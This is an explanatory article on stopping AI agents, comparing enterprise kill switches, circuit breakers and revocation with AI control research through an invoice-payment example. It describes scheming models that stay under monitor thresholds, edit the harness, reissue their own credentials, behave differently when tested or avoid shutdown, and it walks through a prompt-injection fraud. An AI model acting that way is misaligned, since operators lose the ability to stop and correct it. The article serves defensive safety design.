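# Enterprise kill switches and AI control: stopping a faulty agent and stopping an untrusted one

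## What do enterprise kill switches and AI control each try to prevent?

An enterprise kill switch is a mechanism a company uses to stop an AI agent it runs. AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how people can use an AI model safely even if the model is working against them. Both aim to limit the damage an AI system can do while it works, and both rely on monitoring, human checks and some way to shut the system down. But companies mostly plan for an agent that is mistaken or broken, while control researchers plan for one that may be trying to get around their safeguards.

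### Agents and the ways to stop them

An agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts, so that it can act as well as answer. A chatbot that only drafts payment instructions for a clerk becomes an agent if it is given access to the company's bank account. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe agents as systems that pursue loosely specified goals, plan ahead and act without a person involved at every step. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers is not following their advice.

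The model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and carries out the actions it requests. For example, when the model writes a request to pay an invoice, the harness sends the order to the bank. OpenAI warns security teams in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the systems around it. Somebody has to build that isolation separately.

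Companies have three common devices for stopping or restricting an agent, all older than agents. One is the kill switch, which lets an authorised person or program stop the agent. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells one. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an administrator triggers it, and CrowdStrike's software then halts the agent, keeps it from relaunching on the same machine and blocks it from the company network. Halting an agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps, so a switch that does only one may let some of the agent's work continue.

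Two members of the US House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. The bill would apply to the firms that build the models, whereas an enterprise kill switch belongs to the firm that deploys one.

A circuit breaker is an automatic stop that trips when a measured quantity, such as error rate or spending, passes a limit. The name comes from electrical wiring, and Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularised the idea among programmers. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of a program that repeatedly calls a remote service that may hang. The breaker counts timeouts and returns the count to zero whenever a call succeeds. When the count reaches five, the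 breaker trips, and every later call immediately returns an error without reaching the service. A more elaborate version waits, lets one trial call through and resets if that call succeeds.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a capability off without new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, gives the example of a website whose home page has a recommendations panel that takes a lot of computing to generate. Under heavy load, staff switch off the panel and the rest of the site keeps running. For an agent, a tool is the natural thing to put behind a flag. In a conference talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Gupta listed six kinds of flag for agents, including tool access, the agent's level of autonomy and the kill switch itself.

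As that list suggests, people use these words loosely. Hodgson calls some long-lived flags kill switches and compares them to manually operated circuit breakers, while TechTarget, a trade publisher, counts circuit breakers as a type of kill switch. The differences still matter, because a flag lets a company turn off one capability while the agent continues its other work, and a circuit breaker trips without anyone having to act.

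### An invoice agent that pays twice

Suppose a company's agent processes supplier invoices. It makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month, of which 10,000 are payments. The other 990,000 are mostly lookups, such as opening an invoice, finding the matching purchase order, or checking the supplier's record.

OpenAI compares an employee, a conventional program and an agent doing this same job. The program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent can read the correspondence, choose among its tools and carry on when information is missing, which makes it more useful but harder to constrain. In OpenAI's example, the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. An employee would have recognised the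 renewal as a new commitment and referred it to a superior.

That is an error of judgement, but a failure can also have a simpler cause, such as a bug in a software update. Suppose a new version of the harness sends each payment order to the bank twice. The supplier is then paid twice, even though the model correctly asked for one payment.

Whether a circuit breaker catches this depends on what it measures. One that counts errors, like the breaker in the 2014 article, would count none, because the bank accepts both payments. One that counts total tool calls might also miss it, because 10,000 extra payments on top of 1,000,000 calls is a rise of only 1 per cent, which an ordinary busy week could hide. A useful breaker sits between the harness and the bank and compares each payment with earlier payments to the same supplier for the same invoice and amount. A single match may be innocent, since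 suppliers sometimes reuse invoice numbers, so in this example the breaker trips at the fifth match within an hour.

If payments run evenly around the clock, the company makes about 14 an hour. If each one is duplicated, the fifth duplicate goes out after roughly 20 minutes. At an assumed average of $4,000 an invoice, the five duplicates total $20,000, sent to known suppliers who can return it. If nobody had noticed until the accounts closed at the end of the month, the total could have reached $40 million. Once the breaker trips, it refuses further payments and alerts the finance team, while the agent continues to read and match invoices. Staff turn off the payment tool with a feature flag, restore the old version of the harness, test it and then reset the breaker by hand. A self-resetting breaker would be unsuitable here because each trial call might make another duplicate payment.

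All of this depends on what can be called the ordinary assumption, that the agent may be wrong or broken but is not trying to get around the safeguards. The bug does not vary the amounts to avoid a match or pause when the count reaches four. The assumption also covers stranger failures. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. That agent does real harm by following its instructions too literally, but it does not hide what it has done.

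### Knight Capital, August 2012

Failures of this ordinary kind can still ruin a firm. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and it predates AI agents by a decade. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's automated order router mishandled 212 customer orders, and over about 45 minutes the firm bought and sold more than 397 million shares that nobody had asked for. It lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the episode in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

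The router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges until the whole order was filled. Knight had stopped using one of the router's old functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that the old code used to detect when an order was full, and did not retest the code. In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme by installing new code, which reused the flag that had once activated the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter.

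The account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. Its main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when volume was high. The monitor issued no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. The router had no adequate check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since it had one for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had not built one that covered these orders.

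Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the disabled old function. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing, and the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point the team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then ran on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster.

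The SEC criticized Knight for lacking not only software but also a procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved and clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it early would have seemed drastic to people who thought they were a few minutes from a fix. Companies using the kill switches now on sale face the same difficulty in deciding when to use them. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, said of CrowdStrike's switch that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it," as quoted in the Cybernews article *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

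Still, ordinary checks could have solved Knight's problem. A second technician could have caught the missed server, and comparing the 212 orders coming in with the millions going out would have exposed the fault almost at once. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, told brokers to look at every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions", which is the right question for an order router.

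### The question AI control asks

AI control is meant to prevent harm even if a capable AI model is trying to cause it without getting caught. Its safeguards must therefore hold under the adversarial assumption, which is that the model itself may be working against its operator. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, set out this approach in December 2023.

AI control is meant to guard against scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the operator would reject while appearing to cooperate. A scheming invoice agent would process nearly all its invoices well. If it made one payment in 10,000 to serve some aim of its own, the error rate and the count of duplicates might not change, so the breaker from the earlier example could miss the payment while working perfectly.

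An untrusted model is one capable enough that its operator cannot rule out scheming. The label is easy to misread as an accusation. It describes what the operator is in a position to show, and a model can be untrusted for years without ever having had a bad aim. (An agent that an outsider steers, say through instructions hidden in an invoice, is a compromised agent, which is a different problem from a model with aims of its own.)

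A model that nobody can vouch for has to be monitored, but people cannot read a million tool calls a month. One answer is trusted monitoring, in which a model judged unable or very unlikely to scheme checks the actions of an untrusted one. In the invoice case, a weaker model might compare every payment request with the invoice and purchase order, and pass the strangest ones to a person. The audit budget, which is the number of actions that trusted people can examine closely, is small compared with 10,000 payments.

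Guidance for companies also covers agents that may work against their operators. OpenAI tells its enterprise customers that their controls must still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", where misaligned means having aims that differ from the operator's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, though they name no case. They also recommend using several independent monitors to check an agent's reports against the system logs. TechTarget makes the strongest claim, that an agent able to ignore its kill switch will do so. It argues this from how agents pursue goals but gives no evidence, and the claim is too sweeping to base plans on.

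The vocabulary of the two approaches has begun to overlap, but they differ in practice in what a safeguard has to withstand before anyone relies on it. The finance team can test its duplicate-payment breaker by replaying last month's payments with some of them doubled. That test gives good evidence of how the breaker handles bugs, but very little of how it would handle a model that knows the breaker is there and chooses its payments to avoid triggering it.

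| | Enterprise kill switch | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed failure | The agent is wrong or broken, but not in a way aimed at the safeguards | The model may be scheming, and may choose its actions to get past the safeguards |
| What triggers a stop | A measured limit, such as five duplicate payments in an hour, or a person who sees something going wrong | Evidence of bad intent, even before harm is established (shutdown on suspicion) |
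| Who checks | Automatic limits, backed by security and finance staff | A trusted model, backed by trusted people with a limited audit budget |
| What counts as success | The harm stops quickly and the agent returns to work after a repair | The harm stays small even if the model is trying to cause it |

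## Does an ordinary kill switch stop an agent that is not resisting?

An ordinary kill switch often stops only part of what an agent has started, even if the agent does not resist. The switch can end the agent's current task, but by then the agent may have handed work to other programs, which continue without it.

Suppose a faulty data import gives the invoice agent out-of-date bank details for its suppliers at 10 a.m., and the finance team notices at 2 p.m. At 14 payments an hour, the agent has already submitted 56 wrong payments, worth about $224,000, which the bank will release at 5 p.m. It has also started a sub-agent, a second agent that works on its behalf, to email suppliers that their money is on the way. The team presses the kill switch, but whether the bank still releases the $224,000 depends on what the team does next.

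### The steps of a complete stop

The team has to end the running task and should do so in the harness, because the model cannot act once the harness stops carrying out its requests. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is less reliable, because it works only if the model reads the message and complies.

The team must also separately revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the keys and temporary tokens that let it into other systems. OpenAI points out that ending the task might not cancel a token that another service already holds. If the agent gave its sub-agent a token that lasts an hour, the sub-agent can go on sending emails for up to an hour. Revoking the credentials alone may not stop the 56 payments, because the bank checked the agent's permission when it accepted them and may not check again before releasing them. The agent also keeps running, and may retry or look for another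 way to get the invoices paid.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task, so that any token the team overlooks soon expires. Some companies use a credential broker, a service that issues temporary tokens on request. The broker can stop issuing tokens immediately, but staff still have to deal with the ones already issued. OpenAI also advises revoking the narrowest permission that will contain the problem. Here that would mean blocking payments and supplier emails while the agent continues matching invoices to purchase orders.

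The team next has to deal with the sub-agent and the queued payments. It has to know they exist, so the harness needs to record everything the agent starts or schedules. With that record, the team can end the sub-agent and ask the bank to cancel the batch before 5 p.m.

A restart could undo all this work. Companies commonly run important software under a supervisor program that relaunches anything that crashes, and a deliberate kill can look just like a crash. A scheduled job might also start a fresh copy of the agent the next morning with the same wrong bank details, so the team has to block both kinds of restart.

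Stopping the agent does not reverse what it has already done. If some payments had gone out at noon, the company would have to ask the receiving banks to return them. It could not unsend the emails, so it would have to write to the suppliers again. OpenAI's response plan has separate stages after the stop for containment and recovery, and then for a review of what went wrong.

Finally, the team has to confirm that activity has stopped. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) proposes rules for the records this requires. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and has no official standing. Abak treats deciding to stop, sending the order, receiving it, applying it and observing that activity has ended as separate steps, because evidence of one does not establish the next. If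 the order has to reach several systems, a receipt from one is not evidence about the others. The best confirmation comes from a record that neither the sender nor the receiver of the order controls. In the invoice case, that is the bank's list of payments, which should show nothing new from the agent after 2 p.m.

### What agent frameworks do when told to stop

Even ending the running task is less reliable than it sounds. Many companies build their harness on an agent framework, a library of code that runs an agent's steps and includes features for pausing or cancelling them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether those features do what their names suggest in six widely used open-source frameworks. For each possible failure, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show it and had the program log when and how often each action happened. The tests used no AI model because they concerned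 the frameworks' own code.

Khan looked for four main kinds of leak:

- An approval pause holds up one branch of the agent's work, but an action on a parallel branch goes ahead. A person who then clicks "reject" is too late.
- After a pause, the framework runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so an action that came before the pause happens twice.
- The operator cancels a run and sees it end, but a tool that was already working completes its action afterwards.
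- A time limit expires, and the action happens anyway.

All six frameworks leaked in at least two of these ways, as Khan's results show:

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
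| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation result matters most for a kill switch. In the Python frameworks, the leak appeared when a tool ran on a separate thread, which cancellation did not reach. In three of those frameworks, the same tool stopped when Khan wrote it in a form that Python can interrupt. So the outcome may depend on a programming detail that the person using the switch never sees. Khan puts the damage at the one action already under way, so it is usually small. For the invoice agent, that would be one extra payment of about $4,000, compared with the $224,000 waiting at the bank.

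The frameworks' documentation implies that a pause or a cancellation stops everything but does not formally guarantee it, and Khan does not call any of this a bug. The "No" entries show that a framework can avoid some of the leaks. Three frameworks save completed work and so do not repeat it, and the OpenAI kit does not attach its time limit to a tool it cannot interrupt.

To test whether the approval leak would occur with real models, Khan connected four to LangGraph. The leak can occur only when a model requests a consequential action and a harmless one, such as a lookup, in the same turn. Khan picked three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and ran each one 100 times per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action went ahead while the system was waiting for a person's decision. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26,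 and a DeepSeek model for none. The leak occurred every time a model made both kinds of request in the same turn.

Khan acknowledges that the test program's design nearly guaranteed that last result, because it put the approval pause on one branch and the action on another. In a separate test on 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside the pause in the same step went ahead, and all 363 that came after the pause on the same path waited. Putting the approval step directly before a payment is therefore much safer than letting the two run side by side.

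The figure of 215 in 1,200, or 18 per cent, is not a failure rate for everyday use. Khan also examined GPT-4o and Claude on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service written by other researchers, and the gap stayed latent there. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o did put two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches.

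The models tend to be this cautious, but the frameworks don't enforce it. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying code and notifying colleagues, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Public bug reports give some evidence that such failures also happen outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 that directly describe them: six about repeated steps, five about parallel approvals and two about cancelled work that kept running. None describes an action that went through while a person was still deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is plausible but doesn't establish whether it happens in practice.

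Khan's remedy is a gate, a small separate program that must release every action before a tool carries it out. The gate holds each action until a person decides, and refuses actions that someone has rejected, that have already happened or that belong to a cancelled run. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. To check that it did not block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 retail episodes from tau-bench with every request approved immediately. All 20 actions that changed a record went through. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per action, in episodes that lasted over half a minute.

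Khan both built and tested the gate, and 20 episodes is a small trial. A larger limitation is that the gate checks only the actions that pass through it, so an agent can act unchecked through any tool that a developer forgets to connect. Khan shows that the operating system can prevent this by blocking a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, which makes a forgotten tool fail with an error. If the gate breaks down, the agent's actions stop too, which is sensible for payments but would be a nuisance for trivial tasks. The gate does not depend on why an agent proposed an action, so it could also be useful under the adversarial assumption if the agent cannot bypass it.

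### Work that has already left the company

A gate cannot recall an action it has already let through. An agent that runs for hours may leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials it has passed to others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the work continues even though every usual sign of a successful stop is present.

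In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. All three reports are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message already in the queue and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. The confirmation only means that a system accepted the request to cancel. Two common protocols for connecting agents, MCP and A2A, define cancellation as an attempt and do not guarantee that the underlying work has ended.

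Shutting down everything the agent touched could also stop unrelated work. Suppose the remote worker also handles payroll, with separate permission from another department. Killing the worker would stop payroll, but leaving it alone might let it finish the invoice agent's work. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the worker running under only the payroll permission and explicitly recording that change.

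To stop the rest, the operator withdraws the agent's authority at a definite moment and then puts a check, called a fence, at each service that could still act on that authority. The fence runs when the service commits to an action, and it rejects anything that relies on the withdrawn authority. The operator also has to account for messages passing between services, because one service may report that it has nothing left to send and another that it has nothing waiting while a message is still on its way from the first to the second.

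The result is one of three verdicts: the old authority can cause no further action, it still can, or nobody can tell. A timeout or a missing reply counts as "nobody can tell". This rule is useful to any company because an operator under pressure will be tempted to assume that no reply means the stop worked.

Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 small cases, without connecting it to any real outside provider, and all 17 results matched their predictions. A previously scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority, but the service rejected the action when they added a fence, even after a restart. The tests show that the mechanism works as they describe, but not that banks or software suppliers would install it. If an outside service offers no way to check on an action, block it or let it expire, the company can never get past the third verdict.

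### What the kill switches on sale do

In September 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring AI agents, and an AI gateway, a checkpoint where a company can inspect or block agents' requests to the systems they use. The kill switch followed on 3 November and was immediately available to Falcon Guardian customers, as The Indian Express reported in *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

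According to the list of functions in CrowdStrike's announcement, the switch can stop an agent at the gateway now and will be able to stop it on the machine where it runs "soon". *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, in DQ Channels, also describes termination on the machine as the next planned step, although the publicity already describes the switch as ending a rogue agent there, "at the root". Until that function is available, an agent may be able to continue any local work that does not pass through the gateway.

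The current release includes the relaunch block, the network cut-off and a log of every use of the switch. The block covers the machine or group of machines that the administrator selects, so it might not stop a copy that starts elsewhere. CrowdStrike lists no function for revoking tokens that other services hold or for cancelling queued work. Cutting the invoice agent's network access at 2 p.m. would prevent new payments through that network, but the 56 payments would still be at the bank.

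Some rival products cover other steps. According to TechRadar, Straiker's switch can both take an agent offline and revoke its access to particular tools and data, and JetStream Security's can disable one agent without disturbing the rest. Trust3 AI sells a switch that can also trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. A company comparing these products would do better to ask how each one handles each step of a stop than whether it has a kill switch.

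### Knowing when to press it

Ariel Parnes objects that a kill switch does not show anyone when to use it, which is true of every switch that relies on a person. Parnes told Cybernews that a security team first has to detect the harmful behaviour, then work out which agent is responsible, and then act before the damage is done. The finance team in the example took four hours to notice the wrong bank details, so a switch that worked in one second instead of one minute would have made almost no difference.

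CrowdStrike seems to recognise the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Stay in Control'*, it announced alongside the switch that it would buy Fiddler AI, which monitors AI systems, and Dreadnode, which tests them for weaknesses, for a reported total of $495 million. Better monitoring should help a team notice trouble sooner, but someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies a stop.

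People can also fail to press a stop button when the danger is plain. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothes caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, other passengers walked past without pressing the marked stop button. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to press the button and could see the hazard without expertise. A junior employee who sees an agent making odd payments may lack both the authority to stop it and the expertise to recognize the danger.

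Perez, a law professor, also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 reported incidents under rules Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to stop the system for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

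The 80 per cent figure may make stops look rarer than they are, because an incident report may leave out a stop that took place, and a system stopped within minutes may never cause an incident worth reporting. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but both were trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes. Judging what would have made a stop possible is harder still, because it means imagining events that did not happen. The finding about agents is therefore best read as a rough indication.

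It does fit with Khan's tests, though, and together they count against Parnes's claim that stopping an agent is not the hard part. A company may have trouble both deciding to stop an agent and making the stop complete.

### Stand-down drills

A company can rehearse a stop to find out how complete it is. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends giving an agent no access to systems until it has passed, and testing agents together if they will work together. Testing them one at a time could miss a sub-agent that is still sending emails. OpenAI's somewhat looser advice is to run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, and to write down who responds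 and what has to happen before work resumes.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical failure that a drill should catch. An operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. The scenario has the same structure as Zhu and Wang's queue. The article proposes testing under stress whether operators can withdraw authority from every delegated process, with independent records to confirm the result. It adds that staff should be able to keep essential work going without the AI, which for the finance team means paying urgent invoices by hand.

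For the invoice agent, a drill could use a test copy connected to a simulated bank. The team would let the agent start its sub-agent and queue some payments, then press the switch. The team would then try the old tokens from another machine, look for payments still in the bank's queue, and wait past the next scheduled start to see whether the agent restarted. The bank's log would show how many actions went through after the switch was pressed. The team should count the drill as a failure if it cannot account for a payment or a token, and should repeat the drill whenever the agent gains a new tool, since each tool is another place where work can continue after the switch is pressed.

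A drill that begins with the order to stop leaves out the four hours before that order. To test those hours, the company could put the wrong bank details into the test copy without warning the people who monitor it, and time how long they take to press the switch.

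## What changes when the agent may be working against its operator?

A stand-down drill tests how well a company can stop an agent that doesn't resist. An agent working against the company might interfere with the stop, or avoid giving anyone a reason to order one. Some safeguards would still work against such an agent without changes, but others would lose most of their value.

### Faulty, compromised or untrusted

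A company can make three increasingly pessimistic assumptions about its agent. The ordinary assumption is that the agent may be faulty, which covers the duplicated payments and the out-of-date bank details. The second is that an outsider may have compromised the agent. The third is that the model itself is untrusted and may be scheming.

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a document with hidden text telling it to replace one supplier's bank details with the fraudster's own. The model complies because it mistakes the text for an instruction from its operator, not because it has aims of its own. This attack is known as prompt injection. If the company pays that supplier $4,000 every working day, the fraudster collects about $84,000 in a month. The duplicate-payment breaker detects no duplicates, because every payment matches a real invoice and goes out once, so the company doesn't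 find out until the supplier asks about the missing money.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance describe a similar case in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because they correctly record that a trusted agent approved the payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone with lower ones.

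The finance team could protect itself against the hidden text by phoning the supplier, on a number it already has, before accepting new bank details. It could also keep the logs where the agent cannot edit them, stop the agent from changing its own permissions, and check payments in a program outside the model. None of these defences depends on why the agent asked for the payment, so they would also help if the model tried to move the money on its own initiative. A company that wants to prevent fraud therefore already needs many of the defences used in AI control, even if it thinks models will never scheme.

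Under the adversarial assumption, the company may also lack a trustworthy record of the agent's normal behaviour. When an outsider attacks an agent, the company can compare the agent's behaviour before and after the attack began. An untrusted model may have been a threat from the start, including during the trial period and acceptance tests and while it produced the logs that show what normal work looks like.

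Every copy of the model may also share the problem. The fraudster's text affects the agents that read it, whereas the sub-agent that emails suppliers and any second agent that checks payments may run on the same suspect model. Copies with different tasks may behave differently, but if one is suspect, the company cannot assume that another is sound.

The remedy also differs. After the fraud, the team can delete the document, correct the bank details, revoke the stolen access and restart the agent. If the model is scheming, there is no intruder to remove, and a restart brings back the same model. The company has to replace the model or keep using it behind safeguards that do not rely on its good intentions.

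The categories of compromised agent and untrusted model overlap somewhat. The agencies also warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Although an outsider caused the problem, every copy of the model would be dangerous from its first day, and catching the attacker would not repair it. The customer would face much the same problem as with a scheming model.

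Companies have long experience with dishonest employees and outside attackers. A contributor to the online discussion *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI combines the hard parts of both. Like employees, agents need broad and detailed access to do their jobs, and like outside attackers, they can outnumber the defenders. The contributor adds that defenders also have advantages they lack with human employees, such as being able to record everything an agent does and run it through the same situation a hundred times.

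### What an ordinary kill switch takes for granted

Companies that rely on a kill switch tend to assume that failures show up in the metrics, the logs are accurate, the agent cannot reach the switch, past good behaviour predicts future behaviour, and copies of the agent fail independently.

A serious bug will usually change some number that the finance team watches, because nothing steers it away from those numbers. An untrusted model may know or guess what the company measures and stay under the limits. The duplicate-payment breaker trips at the fifth match within an hour, so a model could make four duplicate payments an hour without ever tripping it. At $4,000 each, those payments would total about $11.5 million over 30 days. If the team assumed the model might be working against the company, it would base the limit on how much the company could afford to lose before someone examined the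 accounts.

Whether the logs are accurate depends on who writes them. The harness and the bank can record payments correctly even if the model is dishonest. The model's stated reason for a payment deserves less trust because it comes from the model itself, which is under suspicion. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Its example is an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in a company's file system. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence without any bad aim of its own.

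Keeping the agent away from the switch is also harder than it first appears. Under the adversarial assumption, letting the invoice agent edit the harness's settings could make the switch useless, because the agent could change them before anyone pressed the switch. A company making the ordinary assumption may see the same permission as untidy and leave it for later. The agent may also have indirect ways around the switch. If it can issue new credentials, it may keep its access after its old ones are revoked, and a coding agent that maintains the harness may run on the same model as the invoice agent. The agencies advise that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval.

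A good track record is evidence that ordinary faults are rare. If staff check a month of 10,000 payments and find none wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean month. The calculation assumes that errors strike at random and that conditions stay the same. The second assumption fails if a fraudster turns up next month. It also fails if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, which the agencies say agents may do, or when it has more to gain. A clean month of small payments would then be weak evidence about how the agent will behave once it is allowed to approve large ones.

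The last assumption is that copies fail independently. If two agents each miss 1 in 100 wrong payments and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same payment only 1 time in 10,000. This is too hopeful for two copies of one model even if the model isn't scheming, because a badly scanned invoice that confuses one will probably confuse the other. If the model is scheming, the second copy might deliberately approve whatever the first one did, which would make the second check worthless.

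### Components that halt and components that send false messages

Research on fault tolerance, or how to keep a system working when parts of it fail, began long before AI agents. Researchers in the field distinguish components that halt from components that keep running and may send false messages. The second kind is harder to handle because it can send one machine a message that an invoice is paid and another a message that it is unpaid.

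Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave these failures their usual name, Byzantine faults, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some are traitors who may send contradictory messages. A failing chip can also cause a Byzantine fault, without any malice. Designers still plan as if the faulty machines were conspiring, because a system that survives a conspiracy will also survive an accident affecting the same number of machines.

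This protection requires more machines. Suppose the company keeps its list of paid invoices on *n* machines, of which up to *f* may fail. In the standard setting, called partially synchronous, messages may be late for an unknown period before delays settle down. A machine that has not replied may have halted or just be slow, so the system must be able to proceed with replies from *n* − *f* machines. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines.

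If failed machines only halt, one machine in common is enough, because it will correctly pass on what the earlier group decided. That requires *n* − 2*f* to be at least 1, so the company needs 2*f* + 1 machines. If failed machines may send false messages, *f* of the machines in common could be sending them, so at least *f* + 1 must be in common. That requires *n* − 2*f* to be at least *f* + 1, so the company needs 3*f* + 1 machines. To tolerate one failure, it needs three machines in the first case and four in the second.

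An example with three machines shows why the fourth is necessary. Machines A and C record an invoice as paid, but the message to B is delayed. Someone submits the invoice again, and B queries the others about it. A is slow to reply, and C, which is faulty, falsely reports that the invoice is unpaid. B and C are a majority, so the system pays again. With four machines, every decision needs three, and any two groups of three share at least two machines. At least one of those two is working correctly and has a record of the payment.

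Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved the 3*f* + 1 requirement for a simpler setting, in which messages arrive on time but are unsigned. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that the partially synchronous setting has the same requirement even with signatures.

A company can't use this method to make an untrusted model safe by running more copies of it. The formula works only if no more than *f* machines are bad. Tolerating four copies that may be bad takes 13 machines, and if the other nine run the same model, they may be bad too. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since honest machines could all agree on a payment to the fraudster. The method is more useful for the conventional software around the agent. For example, a company could store its stop orders on four machines so that one corrupted machine could not keep a cancelled permission in effect.

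### The reference monitor

Another old idea, the reference monitor, deals with programs that nobody trusts. James P. Anderson proposed it in the 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources against a list of what that program may do. The study proposed these checks instead of trying to establish which programs were safe.

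The system must invoke the reference monitor on every attempt, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

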